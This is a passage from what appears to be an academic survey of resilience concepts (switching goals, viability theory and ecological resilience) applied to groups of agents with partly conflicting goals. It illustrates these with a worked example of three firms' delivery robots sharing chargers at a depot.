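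This works when an agent changes its methods, as the driverless vehicle does when it lets air out of its tyres. But Leaf and colleagues call a change of goal a "transformation" and leave it out of scope. Their examples are a human manager assigning a new goal and an agent choosing another goal because it judges that it can no longer achieve its current one. Their formalism therefore omits the feature that distinguishes switching resilience from the other notions. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* has a similar limitation, because each agent judges its actions by the same objective before and after the change.

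One could extend the formalism to cover changes of goal. Let 𝒢 be a set of acceptable goals, T a deadline and θ the required probability of success. A system would be resilient if, within time T of the disturbance, it adopted a goal in 𝒢 that it could achieve with probability at least θ. This definition seems adequate for a single agent, but it doesn't specify how the members of a group choose a goal from 𝒢.

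### Agreeing when to switch, to what, and at whose cost

The members of a group first have to agree that a switch is necessary. With one charger at full strength, the depot still serves all its customers, so by the customers' standard it is inside its envelope. If firm C needs 8 parcels an hour to cover its costs and delivers only 4, the depot is outside its envelope by C's standard. Firm A, which gains from the breakdown, has a reason to deny that anything is wrong. Hoffman and Hancock's first measure, the time taken to recognise an anomaly, therefore has no single value for this group, because C may recognise one within the hour while A may never do so.

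Suppose the charger then weakens and the robots can deliver only 18 parcels an hour in total. Everyone now agrees that the old goal can no longer be met. Robot A is fast, B is efficient on short trips and C can carry heavy loads, so the firms prefer different new goals.

| Parcels per hour | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent parcels only | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
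| Nearby addresses only | 3 | 9 | 6 | 18 |
| Heavy parcels only | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |

Suppose also that all three plans are Nash equilibria, so no firm would abandon one alone. The depot would then count as resilient under any of them. The firms cannot use the total to choose a plan, because it is always 18. They cannot settle the choice by majority vote either, because two firms would always prefer another plan. B and C prefer nearby addresses to urgent parcels, A and C prefer heavy parcels to nearby addresses, and A and B prefer urgent parcels to heavy ones.

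Having several workable equilibria helps a team with a common goal, because the team has alternatives if one stops working. In a mixed-motive group, it also gives the members more options to disagree about. The firms could rotate among the three plans, which would give each an average of 6 parcels an hour, but whichever firm is getting 9 will be tempted to delay the next change.

Reassigning roles can raise the total output but leave one owner worse off. Suppose robot B stops delivering and carries fresh batteries to the other two, which then deliver 12 parcels an hour each. The total rises from 18 to 24. A single owner would make this change at once, but with three owners, firm B loses the fees for an average of 6 parcels an hour and earns nothing, while A and C together gain the fees for 12. If A and C pay B the fees for between 6 and 12 parcels an hour, no firm loses. B still has to trust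 them to pay after it has given up its deliveries.

A milder version of this problem occurs in aviation. Hancock and colleagues describe a course by the airline Luxair that warns crews against "working at cross-purposes", which happens when parts of a system pursue different goals. The course recommends communication and a focus on overall success. This advice suits a crew whose members all want to land safely. At the depot, communication would reveal the conflict but not resolve it, because the firms do not agree on what overall success is.

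Bargaining also takes time. If firm A could impose the urgent-parcels plan, the depot would score very well on the time taken to specify new goals, but firm C would be left with 3 parcels an hour. A fairer agreement might take days. That delay can be dangerous if conditions keep getting worse, and in some systems one can calculate the latest time an agreement would still help.

### Which goals must stay fixed

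If a system may change all of its goals, it can pass the test by giving up. The depot could adopt the goal of keeping its batteries full and park all three robots. It would reach this stable state within minutes and need no new resources. To rule out such cases, someone has to decide beforehand which goals the system may not abandon. NASA gave up the Moon landing but kept the goal of bringing the astronauts home alive. Similarly, the depot might be allowed to stop delivering any parcels except medicines.

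A mixed-motive group can disagree about this list too. Firm C would want it to include a minimum income for every firm, but firm A would have little reason to accept that after the breakdown. The firms would probably agree more easily before they knew which charger would fail.

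## Viability: staying within limits

Viability theory is the mathematics of staying within limits, such as a minimum income for every firm. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set it out in his 1991 book *Viability Theory*. Its users list the conditions that must hold (for example, "no battery below 10%") and work out whether the system can keep meeting all of them. They don't need to know the system's best or normal state.

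### The viability kernel

The theory treats a system as something that people or machines can steer. Its state x changes according to

dx/dt = f(x, u), with u in U(x).

The control u is an action, and U(x) is the set of actions available in state x. A constraint set K contains every acceptable state. The viability kernel of K is then

Viab(K) = {x₀ in K : some choice of actions keeps x(t) in K for all t from 0 to T}.

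The viability kernel is the set of starting states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits for the required time T, which may be infinite. A state belongs to the kernel even if every other course of action would take the system outside those limits.

A state can be within the limits but outside the kernel. Suppose a delivery robot's battery loses 1 percentage point a minute, whether the robot is driving or waiting, and must never fall below 10%. A robot with 30% charge that is 25 minutes from an available charger is within the limit, but it would reach the charger with 5%. It is already certain to break the limit, although it won't do so for another 20 minutes. A robot m minutes from the charger is in the kernel when its charge is at least (10 + m)%.

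The kernel also shows when to act. When the robot is 25 minutes from the charger with 60% charge, it can drive in any direction for now. With exactly 35% it is on the edge of the kernel, and the only safe action is to drive straight to the charger.

A related set, the capture basin, suits achievement goals. It contains the states from which some choice of actions brings the system to a given target in time, without leaving K on the way. Suppose the robot leaves the depot with 35% charge for a customer 20 minutes away. It arrives with 15%, so it can deliver the parcel, but it would need 30% to get back safely. An analyst who cares about both the parcel and the robot should therefore make the target "parcel delivered, with enough charge to return".

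A system that has left K can recover if some choice of actions leads it back to the viability kernel. Getting back into K is not enough, because the system might be bound to leave again.

### Farmers, lake users and the cost of restoration

Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, used the kernel to build a measure of resilience. Her example is a lake like those of Carpenter and colleagues, where phosphorus from farms can turn clear water turbid. Let P be the amount of phosphorus in the water and L the amount that people add each year. With her values for most of the constants,

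dP/dt = L − bP + P⁸/(1 + P⁸).

The constant b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus. The last term is the phosphorus that returns from the sediment. It is negligible when P is low but rises steeply around P = 1. A manager can change L by at most 0.1 a year, because farmers need time to change how they work.

Farmers need L to be at least 0.1 to make a profit, and lake users want P to be at most 0.5. These limits, together with a legal cap on L, define K. Martin considers three types of lake, and the one with b = 0.4 is the hardest to restore. If farms there keep to their minimum of 0.1, phosphorus can settle at 0.25, which is acceptable to both groups. If lake users insisted on a maximum of 0.2, the kernel would be empty, and no policy could satisfy both groups for long.

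To measure resilience, Martin gives every possible course of events a cost. The cost is zero if the system never leaves K, and infinite if it is outside K at the end of the period, 50 years in her calculations. If the system leaves K but is back by the end, her simplest measure of cost is the time the lake spends turbid. The resilience of a state to a disturbance is 1 divided by the cost of the best available response.

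Suppose the lake is at L = 0.1 and P = 0.25 when a storm washes in more phosphorus. If farmers refuse to accept any loss, the equation gives these results:

| Phosphorus after the storm | What happens | Cost in years | Resilience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | The water stays clear | 0 | Infinite |
| 0.8 | The water is turbid for about 2.7 years | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | The water never clears | Infinite | 0 |

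If a manager expects storms of various sizes, Martin calculates resilience from the worst one. A lake therefore has a resilience of zero if a storm could bring enough phosphorus to raise it to 0.9, however rare such storms are.

The last row of the table depends on the farmers' refusal. If they cut L to zero over the first year and hold it there, phosphorus peaks at about 0.92 and the water is clear again in less than four years. Martin's second measure of cost allows for such a sacrifice, because it is a weighted sum of the time the lake spends turbid and the farmers' losses. Under this measure, the same lake has a resilience above zero after the same storm. The best response cuts L more deeply as the weight on clear water increases.

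Martin assumes that one institution holds the controls and can afford to change them, and her measure leaves out the cost of doing so. This is reasonable for a government agency with a budget, but at the depot the firms would have to pay for any change.

### Probability and distance

Few systems are as predictable as this model, so Rougé, Mathias and Deffuant add random variation in *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* (2013). Their stochastic viability kernel contains the states from which the system has a high probability of staying within its limits for a long time. They define the probability of resilience as the highest probability that any strategy can give the system of returning to one of these states within a given time. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the period, finds the strategy that achieves this probability.

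Users have to choose the required probability and the period together. A robot with a 99% chance of staying within its limits on any one day has only a 37% chance of doing so for 100 days in a row, if the days are independent. Users also have to decide what counts as ordinary variation. *Resilience and vulnerability in the framework of viability theory* (Rougé, 2013) includes usual uncertainty in the model of how the system changes and treats extreme or surprising events separately. At the depot, daily changes in demand would belong to the model, while the charger failure would be a disturbance.

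Doyen and Béné (2018), in *A generic metric of resilience from resistance to transformation*, measure resilience by the largest shock a system can take and remain viable. This is the distance from the current state to the nearest state outside the kernel. A robot that is 25 minutes from the charger with 40% charge has a margin of 5 points. Unlike the return rate, this distance depends on the units when a shock changes several variables, because someone has to decide how many points of charge equal a minute's drive.

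The size of the kernel depends on what the system may change in response to a shock. Doyen and Béné distinguish five responses:

| Response | What may change |
| --- | --- |
| Resistance | Nothing |
| Absorption | Actions, by a little at a time |
| Adaptation | Actions, freely |
| Adaptive preference | Actions and limits |
| Transformation | Actions, limits and the way the system works |

They prove that resilience never falls, and may rise, with each step from resistance to adaptive preference, as long as the new limits are looser than the old ones. Transformation, however, can lower resilience. In their model of a fishery, one combination of fish stock and fishing effort is not viable under resistance but becomes viable under absorption, adaptation and adaptive preference. The transformation is a technology that doubles the catch from a given effort, which makes the same combination unviable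 again because the fleet now takes too many fish.

Adaptive preference is more troubling in a group, where some members can lower the standard for others. In Doyen and Béné's example, a family lowers its own expectations by moving to a cheaper flat after the father loses his job. In their lake model, the limit on phosphorus rises from 1.4 to 1.6, and the lake becomes more resilient because its users put up with dirtier water. Measured resilience would rise by the same amount if farmers made that decision instead of the users. Similarly, the depot would seem more resilient if firms A and B decided that firm C could manage on four parcels an hour.

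### The case for limits

Viability is attractive for a mixed-motive group mainly because many limits can hold at once without anyone having to convert them into a common unit. Farmers can state a minimum input and lake users a maximum concentration without agreeing on how much clear water a tonne of wheat is worth. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2021) mentions a study of a tourist city with separate limits for the number of visitors, the infrastructure and the quality of the environment. A performance curve would have to combine the three or leave some of them out.

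Viability also needs no equilibrium and no baseline. The depot has no resting point to return to, but we can easily check whether every battery is above 10%. Firms A and C can disagree about whether the old delivery rates were normal and still agree that no robot should end up stranded. Learning is also less of a problem, because the 10% limit stays the same when the robots find better routes. The kernel still has to be recalculated, since a faster robot can safely travel further.

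Another advantage is that the analyst doesn't have to fix the agents' behaviour beforehand. Calculating a basin of attraction requires a rule for what the agents will do in each state, and Martin notes that such rules are often arbitrary. The viability kernel takes every available action into account, so it shows whether the system can remain viable and, at the edge of the kernel, which actions will keep it viable.

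An empty kernel is also informative because, as Doyen and Béné point out, it shows that at least two limits cannot be met together over time. If each of the three firms needs 8 parcels an hour and a weak charger allows only 18 in total, no schedule can meet all three needs. The firms can then negotiate over the limits instead of the schedule.

### One planner or several agents

The ordinary viability kernel has a serious weakness when applied to a group. It contains every state from which some joint plan would keep the system within its limits, as if one planner held all the controls, even if the members would not carry out that plan.

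Suppose robots A and C share one charger and time runs in ten-minute slots. In each slot, a robot gains 20 points of charge if plugged in and loses 10 if working. Neither may fall below 10%. If both are at 10%, only one can charge and the other fails. But if one is at 10% and the other at 20%, both can stay at or above 10% indefinitely if the emptier robot always charges. The kernel therefore contains all the states in which both robots have at least 10% and one of them has at least 20%.

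This calculation assumes that C unplugs when A needs power. If C might stay plugged in indefinitely, even a fully charged A would break its limit within 100 minutes. A's owner needs the guaranteed viability kernel, which contains the states from which A can stay within its limits whatever C does. If v stands for the inputs that A does not control, the difference lies in one extra condition:

- In the ordinary kernel, some choice of u keeps x(t) in K.
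- In the guaranteed kernel, some rule for choosing u keeps x(t) in K for every possible v.

With no restriction on C, A's guaranteed kernel is empty. Suppose a contract allows C at most two slots in a row, after which A gets at least one. A is then safe if it has 30% charge whenever C plugs in. It falls to 10% over two slots, charges back to 30% in the next, and can repeat this forever. The contract helps only by limiting what C can do, since it adds no charging capacity.

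For a group with partly conflicting goals, the ordinary kernel is too optimistic and the guaranteed kernel is usually too pessimistic. C has a reason to overstay at the charger, but not to stay forever, because a robot that never leaves delivers nothing. An analyst could restrict v to behaviour that serves C's interests, but that requires a theory of what C will do, which viability theory does not provide.

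### Differing beliefs about Lake Bourget

Alvarez and colleagues apply the guaranteed kernel to a different kind of conflict, in which stakeholders agree on what they want but disagree about how the system works. Their example is Lake Bourget in France, which received about 300 tonnes of phosphorus in 1974 and has since become much cleaner.

A group can calculate a kernel from each member's model and take the states that all the kernels share. This can work in special cases, as with two fishing fleets that change their effort at the same time, but it can also fail. Alvarez and colleagues give an example in which a mayor and a farmers' representative believe in different values for the lake's constants. One state lies in both kernels but on the edge of the mayor's. According to the mayor's model, only the fastest possible cut in phosphorus will keep the lake viable, but that cut will take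 the lake to a state outside the representative's kernel. The representative would then believe that the lake was lost.

They solve this by embedding all the models in a larger one. Each member can treat the other models as disturbances to their own, so the larger model has the form f(x, u, v), where v represents the disturbance and each member's model corresponds to a value of v. If one member thinks the lake loses phosphorus at a rate of 2.2 and another thinks 2.3, v can take any value from 2.2 to 2.3.

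Theorem 1 of the study states that the guaranteed kernel of this larger model is a "consensus solution": every member's own model predicts that the lake can stay within the limits, and in every state there is at least one action that all members consider safe. This follows because the guaranteed kernel comes with a rule for choosing actions that works for every permitted v. Each member's model corresponds to one of these values, so the rule works in every member's model.

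Alvarez and colleagues tested the method on a fictional committee of four. One member used a model from a published calibration of the real lake. Two others were each unsure about one constant, and the fourth used a different formula for the phosphorus that returns from the sediment. Farms had to be allowed at least 25 tonnes a year, a figure the study describes as arbitrary, and phosphorus in the water could not exceed 24.76 micrograms per litre. The guaranteed kernel was not empty, so the committee could agree on how to manage the lake even though its members' models differed.

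A little more disagreement can leave the kernel empty. With a stricter limit of 15 micrograms per litre, the kernel still contained some states, but none remained when another constant could lie anywhere between 26 and 27 instead of being fixed at 26.9. The method is also more cautious than it needs to be. If one member believes the values of a pair are 2.1 and 100 and another believes they are 2.2 and 80, the larger model must allow for every combination in between, including many that nobody believes.

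The theorem also assumes a good deal of agreement. In the published version (Alvarez et al., 2023), all members must describe the system by the same variables. Their sets of acceptable states must overlap, and so must the actions they are willing to consider. If they don't, the members have to negotiate until they do. Everyone must also share their model, limits and permitted actions with a third party they all trust, which may be software.

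These conditions suit a committee whose members are honest and will carry out the plan, but they are harder to meet when interests conflict. Farmers who need 25 tonnes a year could tell the third party that they need 30, and the calculation would protect the higher figure. The three firms at the depot probably agree on how batteries work but disagree about who should use the charger, and the theorem does not resolve that disagreement.

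### Limits for members and limits for the whole

A group can stay within its limits while some of its members do not. Martin, Alvarez and Kant (2015) studied the viability of both the group and its members in *Micro/macro viability analysis of individual-based models*, using a simplified agricultural cooperative as their example. Suppose such a cooperative needs at least 50 members to pay for its machinery. If a new farm joins whenever an old one goes bankrupt, the cooperative survives even though many of its members do not. The cooperative would fail if every farm left, even if they all did well by leaving.

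In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) divide the possible starting states of a group of organisms by which members survive, which die and in what order. One of their models has two cells, each of which dies if the concentration of an essential molecule inside it falls below 0.1 or rises above 10. Cell 2 helps cell 1 make its molecule, while cell 1 hinders cell 2.

The starting states fall into six regions:

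| What happens first | What happens next |
| --- | --- |
| Neither cell dies | Both settle at a shared equilibrium |
| Cell 1 has too little | Cell 2 survives alone |
| Cell 1 has too much | Cell 2 survives alone |
| Cell 1 has too little | Cell 2 has too little and dies |
| Cell 2 has too little | Cell 1 has too little and dies |
| Cell 2 has too little | Cell 1 has too much and dies |

Cell 1 cannot survive for long without cell 2, which it hinders. When cell 1 is alone, its concentration falls to the lower limit if it starts below about 2.49 and rises to the upper limit if it starts above that. Cell 2 can survive alone if its concentration is above 3.15 when cell 1 dies. A single viability kernel for the pair would contain only the states from which both cells survive, so it would not distinguish between the other five regions.

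McShaffrey and Beer find the boundaries between regions by working backwards from critical events. One boundary consists of the paths that just touch a limit without crossing it. Another consists of the paths on which both cells die at the same moment, and it separates the states where cell 1 dies first from those where cell 2 does. A third, the collapse manifold, leads to deaths that leave the survivor exactly at its own tipping point. In a model of a single moving cell, this method revealed two thin regions of death that did not show up in brute-force simulations of a million starting points on each of nine slices through the state space.

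This approach could help trace a cascade at the depot. If firm C withdraws, for example, the analyst can ask whether A and B would still be viable without it. But equations determine everything the cells do, whereas C can threaten to leave, bargain or change its mind.

### The cost of calculation

Large groups are a problem for all these methods. The usual way to compute a kernel is to lay a grid over the state space and discard the points from which the system cannot stay within its limits. With 100 values for each variable, a grid for two variables has 10,000 points. Three robots, each with a battery level and a position, have six variables, so their grid has a trillion points.

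Alvarez and colleagues note that calculation time generally grows exponentially with the number of variables. The Lake Bourget model has only two, but the first calculation for the committee still took more than 15 minutes. Adding the uncertain constant that emptied the kernel raised the time for the stricter limit from about 21 minutes to almost two hours.

McShaffrey and Beer's method is also hard to apply to many agents, because it requires a separate analysis for every combination of surviving agents. Each additional agent doubles the number of combinations, so 10 agents have 1,024 and 20 have more than a million. If the agents all follow the same equations, it may be enough to count how many are alive, which reduces the cases for 20 agents to 21. This works for a fleet of identical robots, but less well for firms with different needs.

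### Who sets the limits, and how to measure success

Some limits come from nature, such as the smallest population from which a species can recover. Others are social choices, and Doyen and Béné give the poverty line as an example. The choice of limit can determine whether a system passes, as the choice of competence envelope did. After the charger fails, the depot still delivers 30 parcels an hour, which meets a lower limit of 24 in total. It does not meet a lower limit of 8 for each firm, although that also adds up to 24.

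Viability theory also doesn't distinguish between meeting the minimum and exceeding it. Once every firm has its 8 parcels, the theory doesn't specify how to share the remaining 6. This may be an advantage if the firms can agree on a minimum but not on a fair division, though it will not satisfy a firm that believes it is entitled to the extra parcels.

Leaf and colleagues complain that viability can handle only goals defined by a threshold, and they are largely correct. "Deliver as many parcels as possible" has no threshold, although an analyst can approximate it by raising the required number until the kernel is empty. With several firms, the analyst also has to decide whose number to raise. If the depot can deliver 18 parcels an hour, it might guarantee 6 to each firm, or 9 to C and fewer to the others.

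They also complain that viability lacks metrics, but Martin's work is a clear counterexample. Her cost of restoration, published 19 years earlier, distinguishes a lake that recovers in one year from one that takes ten. Doyen and Béné's distance to the edge of the kernel distinguishes between states that need no restoration, which all have infinite resilience under Martin's measure.

The metrics are less helpful for predicting what a group will do. Suppose each firm needs 8 parcels an hour, the charger takes five hours to repair, and the robots keep taking turns. Firm C is then below its limit for five hours, so the cost is 5. But resilience as Martin defines it depends on the lowest-cost response available. If robot A could make room for C at once and still deliver 8 parcels an hour, the cost would be zero and the depot's resilience infinite, even if firm A did not intend to give up its place.

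## Ecological resilience: absorbing disturbance while keeping the system's identity

Ecological resilience is a system's ability to absorb disturbance and remain the same system. It does not require the system to return to an earlier state or stay within preset limits. A forest can lose most of its trees and still be resilient if the same species grow back and interact as before.

The idea comes from *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973), which separated two properties that ecologists had tended to treat as one. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is the ability to absorb change while keeping the same relationships between populations. The two are still easy to confuse. For example, *Modeling social resilience* (Schweitzer, Andres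 and colleagues, 2022) quotes Holling's definition of stability as his account of resilience.

### Wide fluctuations and sudden collapses

Holling's main example of an unstable but resilient system is the spruce-fir forest of eastern Canada. The spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the trees, is usually very rare there because predators and parasites keep its numbers down. But when a run of dry years coincides with large stands of mature fir, the budworm escapes control and destroys most of those trees. When Holling wrote, this had happened six times since the early 1700s.

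Budworm outbreaks help maintain the forest, where fir, spruce, birch and budworm all persist because their numbers fluctuate so much. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch. An outbreak kills mainly fir, which gives the other two trees room to grow, while a dense growth of young fir provides food for later generations of budworm.

The trout of Lake Michigan had the opposite history. From 1898 to 1940 the annual catch stayed at around six million pounds. It then rose for four years before collapsing, and by the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The immediate cause was probably the sea lamprey, a predator that had reached the lake through a canal, but the lake had very few lampreys at the time. Holling argues that decades of fishing had already made the trout population fragile, and that some other unexpected event would have destroyed it if the lamprey had not.

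A small change to the earlier example of the deer herd shows how a steady catch can hide this danger. Suppose that deer have trouble finding mates when there are few of them, so that the herd shrinks whenever it has fewer than 20 animals. If hunters take h deer a year, the herd changes according to

dx/dt = 0.5x(1 − x/100)(x/20 − 1) − h.

| Deer taken per year | Size of the steady herd | Size below which it collapses | Margin | Return time in years |
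| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 86 | 52 | 34 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 78 | 63 | 15 | 2.7 |
| 27 | None | Always collapses | None | None |

Hunters who take 25 deer a year see a steady herd and a steady catch. But if a hard winter kills 16 deer and the hunting continues, the herd will die out. Without hunting, it could have lost 79 and recovered. The hunters can still save a shrinking herd if they stop while it has more than 20 animals, but below that it will die out whatever they do. Holling describes something similar in the Great Lakes, where herring, whitefish and sturgeon did not recover after people fished them less.

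Holling also cites Watt's analysis of thirty years of data on Canada's major forest insects. Populations in harsh climates fluctuated widely but survived extreme weather, while those in milder climates were steadier but less able to cope with extremes. This is good evidence that a less stable population can be more resilient, but it does not establish that fluctuation causes resilience, since populations in harsh places may have adapted to the conditions there. Holling concedes that his own cases are a biased sample, because few systems had long records and some badly disturbed ones had recovered fully.

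### Measuring a basin of attraction

Holling's examples led later researchers to a geometric definition, in which a system is resilient if it stays in the same basin of attraction. Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), in *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, describe several aspects of this:

- Latitude is how much a system can change before it loses its ability to recover, which is roughly the width of the basin.
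- Resistance is how hard it is to change the system.
- Precariousness is how close the system currently is to the edge of the basin.
- Panarchy is the influence of larger and smaller systems on the other three aspects, such as the effect of a city's electricity prices or one firm's debts on the depot.

A system can be precarious and resistant at once. Walker and colleagues give the example of the human body, whose best temperature is close to one that would kill it. People survive because the body strongly regulates its temperature.

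Latitude can mislead when a basin is lopsided. Without hunting, any herd of more than 20 deer ends up at 100, so the basin has no upper edge and its width is infinite. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* recommends using the distance to the nearest edge instead, which here is 80 deer, from the stable size of 100 down to 20. Precariousness depends on the herd's current size, so a herd of 30 is only 10 deer from the edge.

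The same paper criticises how Walker and colleagues explain resistance. They picture a basin as a valley and suggest that steep sides make the system hard to move. But steepness represents how strongly the system tends to return after a disturbance, which may have little to do with how far the disturbance pushes it. For instance, the features that protect plants from fire differ from those that help them regrow afterwards.

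Steepness does matter when disturbances come in quick succession, because a slow system will not have recovered from one before the next arrives. The return rate, usually a measure of engineering resilience, is therefore relevant to ecological resilience too. A falling return rate can also warn that a system is nearing collapse. In the table, the herd takes longer to recover as hunting brings it closer to collapse, a pattern called critical slowing down.

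Basin stability is a more practical measure for systems with many variables. An analyst picks random starting states from a chosen range, simulates what happens from each and calculates the share that return to the desired attractor. If the range is 0 to 100 deer, basin stability is about 80% without hunting and 37% when hunters take 25 a year. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of samples, not the number of variables, which is a large advantage over the grids used to compute viability kernels. With 1,000 samples and a true value of 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points.

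The result depends heavily on the range, however. Extending it to 200 deer raises the basin stability of the unhunted herd to 90%, although the herd itself has not changed. Random samples can also miss a thin region of dangerous states, and a system can have a high average even when its current state is close to the edge of the basin. *Resilience of dynamical systems* lists basin stability as one of twelve measures of ecological resilience, and an analyst would usually want several of them. Proverbio and colleagues propose calculating the probability that a system keeps a given attractor under random disturbances.

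The picture of valleys also cannot fully represent cycles, which can arise when agents have conflicting goals. For example, two robots with opposed preferences about when to charge may keep adjusting to each other forever. Such a cycle can still be an attractor with a basin, but a ball that only rolls downhill cannot follow it, because the ball never returns to where it started.

### What has to stay the same

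A system can leave its basin of attraction and still be recognisably the same system. In 1973 Holling counted forests as resilient even when fires or insects moved them between basins over several decades. Later he, like others, required a resilient system to stay in the same basin. Walker and colleagues define resilience as keeping "essentially the same function, structure, identity, and feedbacks" and then equate this with staying in one basin.

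*Change and Identity in Complex Systems* (Cumming and Collier, 2005) treats a system as the same system as long as its essential components and relationships continue through time and space. To use this idea, an analyst has to list what is essential. For the depot, the essentials might be that at least two independent firms operate there, share the chargers by agreement, and deliver parcels to the same town.

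Judging the depot by its identity can lead to a different conclusion than judging it by its basin. Suppose the firms replace turn-taking with a booking system and settle into a new daily pattern. The depot has moved to a different attractor, but it still has everything on the identity list. Now suppose firm A buys the other two and runs the three robots exactly as before. Batteries, positions and deliveries follow the same pattern, so the depot is still in its basin, but it has lost part of its identity because there are no longer separate firms to reach agreements.

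Real cases can be hard to classify. Walker and colleagues describe cattle ranches in southeastern Zimbabwe that became wildlife reserves after a severe drought in the early 1980s. The owners removed the livestock and fences, and began to manage the land together for tourism and hunting. Walker and colleagues regard this as a transformation into a new system, because describing it requires new variables, though they admit that the boundary between resilience and transformation is fuzzy. Someone who defined the system as "people making a living from this land" could reasonably call it resilient instead.

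### Groups with changing members

Ecological resilience suits groups of agents in ways that the other classical definitions do not. It allows members to join and leave as long as the essential relationships continue. If firm B withdraws and firm D takes its place under the same charging agreement, the depot keeps its identity even though a third of its robots are new. Like viability, ecological resilience does not require the system to have a resting point, and Holling's version also allows the group to move between several ways of working.

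Holling's example of tent caterpillars shows how differences between members can help a group persist. On a peninsula of Vancouver Island, the caterpillars range from sluggish to very active. In good years, active ones colonise new places. Many of their active offspring then leave, so each local population becomes more sluggish until it collapses. The species survives on the peninsula because some places are always suitable, and colonists can spread from there when the weather improves. If every caterpillar behaved in the best way for one place, the whole population would probably be more vulnerable.

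The approach also does not require predicting the next disturbance. Holling recommends keeping options open and preserving variety because future events will be unexpected. For a depot, this might mean keeping robots with different kinds of batteries, even if one kind is cheaper in a normal week.

But in these examples, only the population or the forest as a whole persists. Most local groups of caterpillars eventually die out, and each budworm outbreak kills a great many trees. An ecologist studying the forest may accept these losses, but firm C would strongly object if the depot survived by letting one firm after another go bankrupt.

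### When a bad state is resilient

Under this definition, a system can be resilient whether or not it is worth keeping. Farmers, for example, have found insect pests extremely hard to eliminate. Walker and colleagues write that resilience is "not always a good thing" and that managers sometimes have to overcome it.

Some resilient arrangements suit the members but harm outsiders. Suppose the three firms form a cartel and double their delivery fee. If one of them cuts its price, the others cut theirs even further until it gives in. The cartel can survive a change of manager, a fall in demand or the replacement of one firm by another. This makes it highly resilient, although customers would prefer a cartel that collapsed easily.

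A deadlock can be resilient even if it harms every member. Suppose robots A and C share a charger, and each can either take turns or overstay. They deliver these numbers of parcels an hour:

| | C takes turns | C overstays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A takes turns | A 10, C 10 | A 2, C 8 |
| A overstays | A 8, C 2 | A 5, C 5 |

Let p be the probability that A takes turns and q the probability that C does. A can expect 2 + 8q parcels if it takes turns and 5 + 3q if it overstays, so taking turns is better only if q is above 0.6. The same is true for C. Suppose both robots learn by gradually doing more of whatever pays better. A standard model of this is

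dp/dt = a p(1 − p)(5q − 3) and dq/dt = c q(1 − q)(5p − 3),

where a and c are the speeds at which A and C learn. The model has two attractors. In one, both robots always take turns and deliver 10 parcels an hour each. In the other, both always overstay and deliver 5.

If the robots learn at the same speed, nearly two-thirds of all possible starting values of p and q lead to the deadlock, so it has the larger basin. Measured by basin stability, the deadlock is therefore more resilient than the better outcome.

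In a keynote lecture also titled *Resilience*, Schweitzer (2026) calls a similar pattern the "tragedy of the social planner". A planner designs a system that performs well but is unstable. After a shock, the system collapses into a state that performs badly and is hard to change, such as a corrupt administration. The two robots fit this pattern, but only because a robot that takes turns delivers so few parcels when its partner overstays. If it delivered 4 parcels an hour in that case instead of 2, taking turns would be the better choice whenever the other robot did so more than a third of the time, and the better outcome would have the larger basin. The pattern is common enough to check for, but it does not always hold.

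### Agents that learn and look ahead

Ecologists usually treat a basin's edges as the result of biology and weather, not of choices made by the fish. In a group of people or programs, the agents' learning helps determine where the edges are.

Suppose robot A starts by taking turns 80% of the time and C 40% of the time. This gives C a reason to take turns more often and A a reason to do so less often. If they learn at the same speed, C passes 60% before A drops below it, and both end up always taking turns. If A learns twice as fast as C, A drops below 60% first, and both end up always overstaying. The rewards and the two attractors are the same in both cases. An upgrade that makes one robot learn faster can therefore move the group from one basin to the other, even if no robot's behaviour changes at the time of the upgrade.

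Foresight can end the deadlock. If A understands how C learns, it can take turns every time and wait. As long as C takes turns occasionally, it will discover that it does better that way, and the two will reach the better outcome. But A delivers fewer parcels at first. If C takes turns only 10% of the time, A delivers 2.8 an hour instead of the 5.3 it would get by overstaying. If both robots have foresight, each may prefer to wait for the other to accept this initial loss, so the deadlock can continue even though both know how to end it.

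Agents can also change the rewards. Walker and colleagues use the term "adaptability" for people's capacity to influence a system's resilience, which includes moving the edges of its basins. If the firms imposed a fine worth two parcels an hour on any robot that overstayed, taking turns would be a robot's better choice whenever the other robot took turns more than 20% of the time, down from 60% without the fine. The group would then reach the better outcome from many more starting points.

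This is encouraging for a group that agrees on which basin it wants. But Walker and colleagues note that groups of people often disagree about this, and agents who disagree may try to move the same edge of a basin in opposite directions. For example, firm A might support a fine for overstaying when one charger is broken and A has the best parking place, while firm C opposes it. Measurements of the basin before the breakdown would then be a poor guide to the basin afterwards.

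An analyst could include everything the agents learn, believe and negotiate in the system's state. In principle, this makes the landscape fixed again, but the analyst would need to know how each agent revises its beliefs about the others. A small mistake about learning speeds could lead the analyst to place the group in the wrong basin, as it would with robots A and C.

### Disagreement about identity

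Members can also disagree about what defines the system. Suppose the charger is never repaired, firm A gradually takes over most of the deliveries, and firms B and C survive on a few parcels a day. Firm A may regard the depot as resilient because three firms still share a charger and serve the town. Firm C may think the original depot no longer exists, because it saw the depot as a partnership of equals.

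The firms agree on all the facts, so measuring the depot cannot settle this dispute. They could reduce the problem by listing the essential components and relationships before a disturbance. An analyst could then report which items survived instead of giving a single verdict. But the firms may disagree about the list, just as they may disagree about which goals must stay fixed.

Ecological resilience is a useful concept only if we specify which changes would end the system's identity. Almost any system would qualify as resilient if any continuing activity at the depot counted as the same system, but no group that learns could qualify if every change counted as a loss of identity.

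### Robustness and adaptivity among software developers

Schweitzer and colleagues think that ecological concepts need substantial changes before they can describe teams and other social groups. Ecologists can often separate a normal period from a shock and the recovery that follows, but a team may face a new disruption before it has dealt with the last one. Schweitzer and colleagues therefore measure resilience from a group's current structure and its options for change, instead of waiting for a shock.

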